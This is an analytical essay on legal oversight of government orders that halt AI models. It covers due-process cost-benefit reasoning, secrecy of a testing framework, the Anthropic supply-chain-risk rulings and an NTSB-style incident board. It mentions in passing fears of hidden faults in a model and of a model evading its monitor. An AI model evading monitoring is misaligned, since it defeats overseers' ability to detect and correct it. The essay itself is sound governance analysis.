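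Courts generally decide how much process is due by weighing the private interest, the risk of a mistake and how much a further safeguard would reduce it, and the burden on the government. Take the hypothetical suspension described earlier, which would cost $200 million and avert 60 percent of a $5 billion loss over two weeks, with a 10 percent chance that the danger is real. If the harm would accrue evenly, each hour of delay costs about $0.9 million on average. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the developer's reply would expose a false alarm and save the $200 million. Hearing the developer first is then worth $20 million, which is far more than a two-hour delay would cost and about the same as the cost of a one-day delay.

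If the attack could spread within minutes, the official should suspend the model first and hear the developer the next morning. Due process allows that in a real emergency. Once the model is off, the argument for withholding the evidence weakens quickly.

Anthropic had received only verbal evidence when the Fable 5 order took effect, so *Ralls* would have given it a serious argument for seeing any unclassified report the order was based on. The company would first have had to show that the order took away something the law protects. Courts have long said that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries, though the company also lost business at home. Constitutional claims matter more under the 2018 export-control statute than elsewhere, because Congress exempted most decisions under it from the usual judicial review of agency decisions.

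### The case for secrecy and deference

Officials have good reasons to keep attack methods and intelligence sources from the public. They can also argue that judges should defer to them about danger, because judges see one case at a time and usually lack technical staff, and voters cannot remove a federal judge who guesses wrong. According to Law&Crime, the government argued in its dispute with Anthropic that deference is "at its apex" when an official predicts a threat to national security.

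The White House presented its framework for testing frontier models to companies on 4 August 2026 and decided not to publish it. Nolan reported that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said it did not clearly define either condition. A mix of administration officials conducts the reviews, and no single agency is in charge. The framework appears to exclude models whose weights anyone can download, including the Chinese models that most worry officials in Washington.

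A Semafor column partly defended secrecy on the grounds that the framework would give the government early knowledge of models that could help with both cyberattack and defence, and that the government would want to keep this knowledge private. It conceded that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, and suggested that the government had little worth hiding because the science of testing was so young. That seems to be a reason to publish the methods, since outside researchers are most likely to notice what a young method misses.

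The White House could publish which models qualify, who reviews them and what happens after a bad result, while keeping the test questions classified. Keeping the questions secret also makes it harder for developers to train models on them. Secret criteria are more troubling, because a developer whose model failed could not show that officials had misapplied the standard or had applied an easier one to a rival. Nolan quotes critics who share this concern but want opposite policies. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants enforceable rules, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute fears an arbitrary licensing regime.

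### What the Anthropic rulings revealed

Critics of secrecy claims usually argue that secrecy can hide a poor diagnosis as easily as a sensitive source. A B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it, although no judge had read it. When relatives obtained the report around 2000, they found little about the equipment and much about poor maintenance. An appeals court declined to reopen the case in 2005, reasoning that the Air Force could have believed even ordinary details of a bomber might help an enemy.

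A more recent example is Anthropic's legal challenge to the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon used two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August 2026 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and violated the narrower statute. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the evidence behind the label in unusual detail.

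The government's whole rationale for the designation was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was then negotiating the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic. The Pentagon's rules assigned the risk assessment to a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. Michael dated the memorandum 2 March, three days after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation and called his decision final. The White House later asked Michael to design its process for reporting AI incidents.

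Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model, Claude, in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot reach or change a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests every new version before use. The government did not contest this and instead cited the risk that a future version might contain hidden faults. Lin thought Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the misunderstanding if anyone had asked. Secrecy did not justify the failure to ask, because the government later filed the entire record on the court's public docket.

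The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a broader statute from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a full account of the ruling.

| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Does the statute require hostile intent? | Yes. It concerns an "adversary" who might commit sabotage | No. It covers anyone who might manipulate how a product works |
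| Did Anthropic's speech cause the label? | Yes, substantially | No. The cause was its refusal of a contract term |
| Did it matter that Anthropic could not change an installed model? | Yes. The central fear was unfounded | Little. Anthropic shapes each new version through training |
| Did the government have to consult Anthropic first? | Yes. Nobody had shown any urgency | No. It could hear Anthropic afterwards |
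| Did it have to examine milder measures? | Yes, and it recorded no real discussion of them | It could make "a clean break" |

The different statutes explain the difference in the first row, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. But they don't explain why the courts disagreed over due process, since both were applying the same Constitution to much the same events. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, notes that the majority called for "more deference" on national security. The court had shown the same caution in April, when it refused to suspend the label during the lawsuit. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against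 having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

The September ruling is also hard to reconcile with *Hesai*, which another panel of the same court had decided five weeks earlier. The majority treated any lack of early notice under the statute as harmless because Anthropic received the supporting material on 19 March and replied, and Hegseth still refused on 3 June to reconsider. Although Anthropic got more process than Hesai did, a reply to an official who has already announced his decision is worth much less than one he reads beforehand, and the *Hesai* panel refused to assume that an early reply would have been useless.

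Defenders of the Pentagon have a reasonable point about its choice of supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an armed force faces when its vendor reserves control over lawful uses. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could buy its AI elsewhere. But declining to buy from a company takes less evidence to justify than warning every other customer that it is dangerous.

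Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in mid-November.

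Both rulings show how a court might treat a halt order, though neither concerns one. A deferential court may accept a sound reason that appears beside an unsound one, even if officials acted on the unsound one. Judges can limit this by holding officials to the reasons they gave at the time. Quinn Emanuel's *Litigator of the Week* (2026) recounts that the D.C. Circuit did so in August in a case about the drone maker DJI. It held that a lower court could not uphold a Pentagon designation on reasoning the agency had never put forward.

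### Making an official answerable

That rule works only if somebody wrote the reasons down. For the invented attack on hospital records, a one-page record might show that at 4:10 p.m. on Friday the secretary suspended the model's use as an agent until the same time on Monday. It would also include the evaluators' estimate of a 10 percent chance of real danger, made with low confidence, her reason for rejecting a full suspension, which was the harm to users, and one adviser's reasons for disagreeing. US law already requires something similar for covert action, one of the most secret things a government does. The president must approve each operation in a written finding, and when there is no time to write one first, it must follow within 48 hours.

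Requiring officials to give written reasons is not enough. The narrower supply-chain statute required Hegseth to determine in writing that no milder measure was reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he had considered. He signed a sentence saying that none was, then sent six identical letters to congressional committees without the required discussion of alternatives. A better law would require the official to name at least one milder measure and explain why it would fail, and would bar anyone negotiating with the company from writing the technical assessment.

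Court review can also come too late. Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Lin provisionally blocked the Pentagon's measures after 17 days, which is quick for a federal court, and the D.C. Circuit ruled after 200 days. The Fable 5 suspension lasted 18 days. If a developer had sued on the first day of that suspension and won relief as quickly as Anthropic did in California, it would have regained access only one day early.

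An expiry date on a halt order can protect users without anyone having to sue, because the official must justify continuing the order. American experience with emergency powers suggests that the date would achieve little unless a court had to approve any extension based on a new technical finding. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which takes a short notice and no new evidence. Presidents have kept renewing the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

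Reports to the legislature are useful mainly for questions that a court will not ask, such as whether officials treated rival companies alike. A committee can receive classified evidence, compare successive orders, and question the adviser who disagreed, if the record names that adviser. But a committee led by the president's party may not want to ask such questions, and few legislators could tell from a transcript whether a model had evaded its monitor.

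### Who should investigate afterwards

Somebody without a stake in the decision should therefore establish the facts. AISI and CAISSI could not always do this, because AISI has run a test that went wrong and CAISSI may have advised the official under review. US aviation has long separated investigation from regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every US civil aviation accident and major accidents in other forms of transport, but the power to write rules, ground aircraft and fine airlines belongs to regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Because the NTSB does not regulate, it can criticise the regulator without defending its own earlier choices.

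An army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River in January 2025, killing 67 people. Within six weeks, NTSB investigators had found that the FAA's own data recorded thousands of times helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near Reagan National Airport. The NTSB urgently recommended closing a stretch of the helicopter route when certain runways were in use, and the FAA restricted the route within days.

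The NTSB has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967 and has long said that recipients adopt about 80 percent of them. That is impressive for a body that cannot compel anyone to act, but the NTSB itself judges whether a response is acceptable, and it may accept a different remedy from the one it proposed. The rate also doesn't reflect how quickly recipients act or how important each recommendation is. Around 1970, the NTSB began calling for systems that automatically stop a train before a collision. Congress did not require them until 2008, after 25 people died in a crash in California, and railways finished installing them in 2020.

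The transportation secretary must respond to each NTSB recommendation within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any part of it. This duty probably explains some of the NTSB's influence, because a regulator that rejects a warning leaves a dated refusal that later investigators can find. An official who decides whether to halt an AI model could likewise be required to give reasons for the decision by a deadline.

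The United States tried to copy this design for computer security. President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) by executive order in 2021, but gave it much less independence.

| | NTSB | CSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute | Executive order |
| Members | Five, full-time, whom the Senate confirms | Part-time officials and industry experts |
| Can compel evidence? | Yes, by subpoena | No |
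| Can regulate? | No | No |
| Must officials answer its recommendations? | Yes, the transportation secretary within 90 days | No |
| Record | More than 15,000 recommendations | Three published reports |

The CSRB still did some valuable work. In 2024 it found that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into senior US officials' email, and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Its choice of subjects was less reassuring. Biden ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds breach, in which Russian hackers broke into several federal agencies' networks, but it reviewed the Log4j flaw instead and never published a review of SolarWinds. Critics also objected that members worked for competitors of the companies under investigation.

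In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB). The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into American telephone companies, and it never finished the investigation.

A board that investigates AI incidents would need the NTSB's powers even more than the NTSB does, because a developer can hold nearly all the evidence on its own servers, whereas wreckage lies where the public can see it. The NTSB lets manufacturers and airlines help gather facts, because they know the aircraft best, but keeps them out of the final analysis. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (1999) warned that even this arrangement created conflicts of interest and urged the NTSB to use more outside experts. Investigators of an AI incident would depend on the developer at least as heavily,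 so they would need their own engineers and enough computing power to rerun the model.

The board should also review the official's decision. NTSB investigations often take more than a year, so no board could tell an official whether to lift an order the day after it was issued. It could establish later whether the evidence supported the order, and publish an account that left out anything an attacker could use. Federal law keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. An AI board could have the same rule.

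A statute would not fully protect such a board. In May 2025 President Trump removed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice-chair, before his term ended. But the NTSB's staff continued their investigations, including the one into the Potomac collision, whereas the CSRB's inquiry into Salt Typhoon had ended when its members were dismissed.
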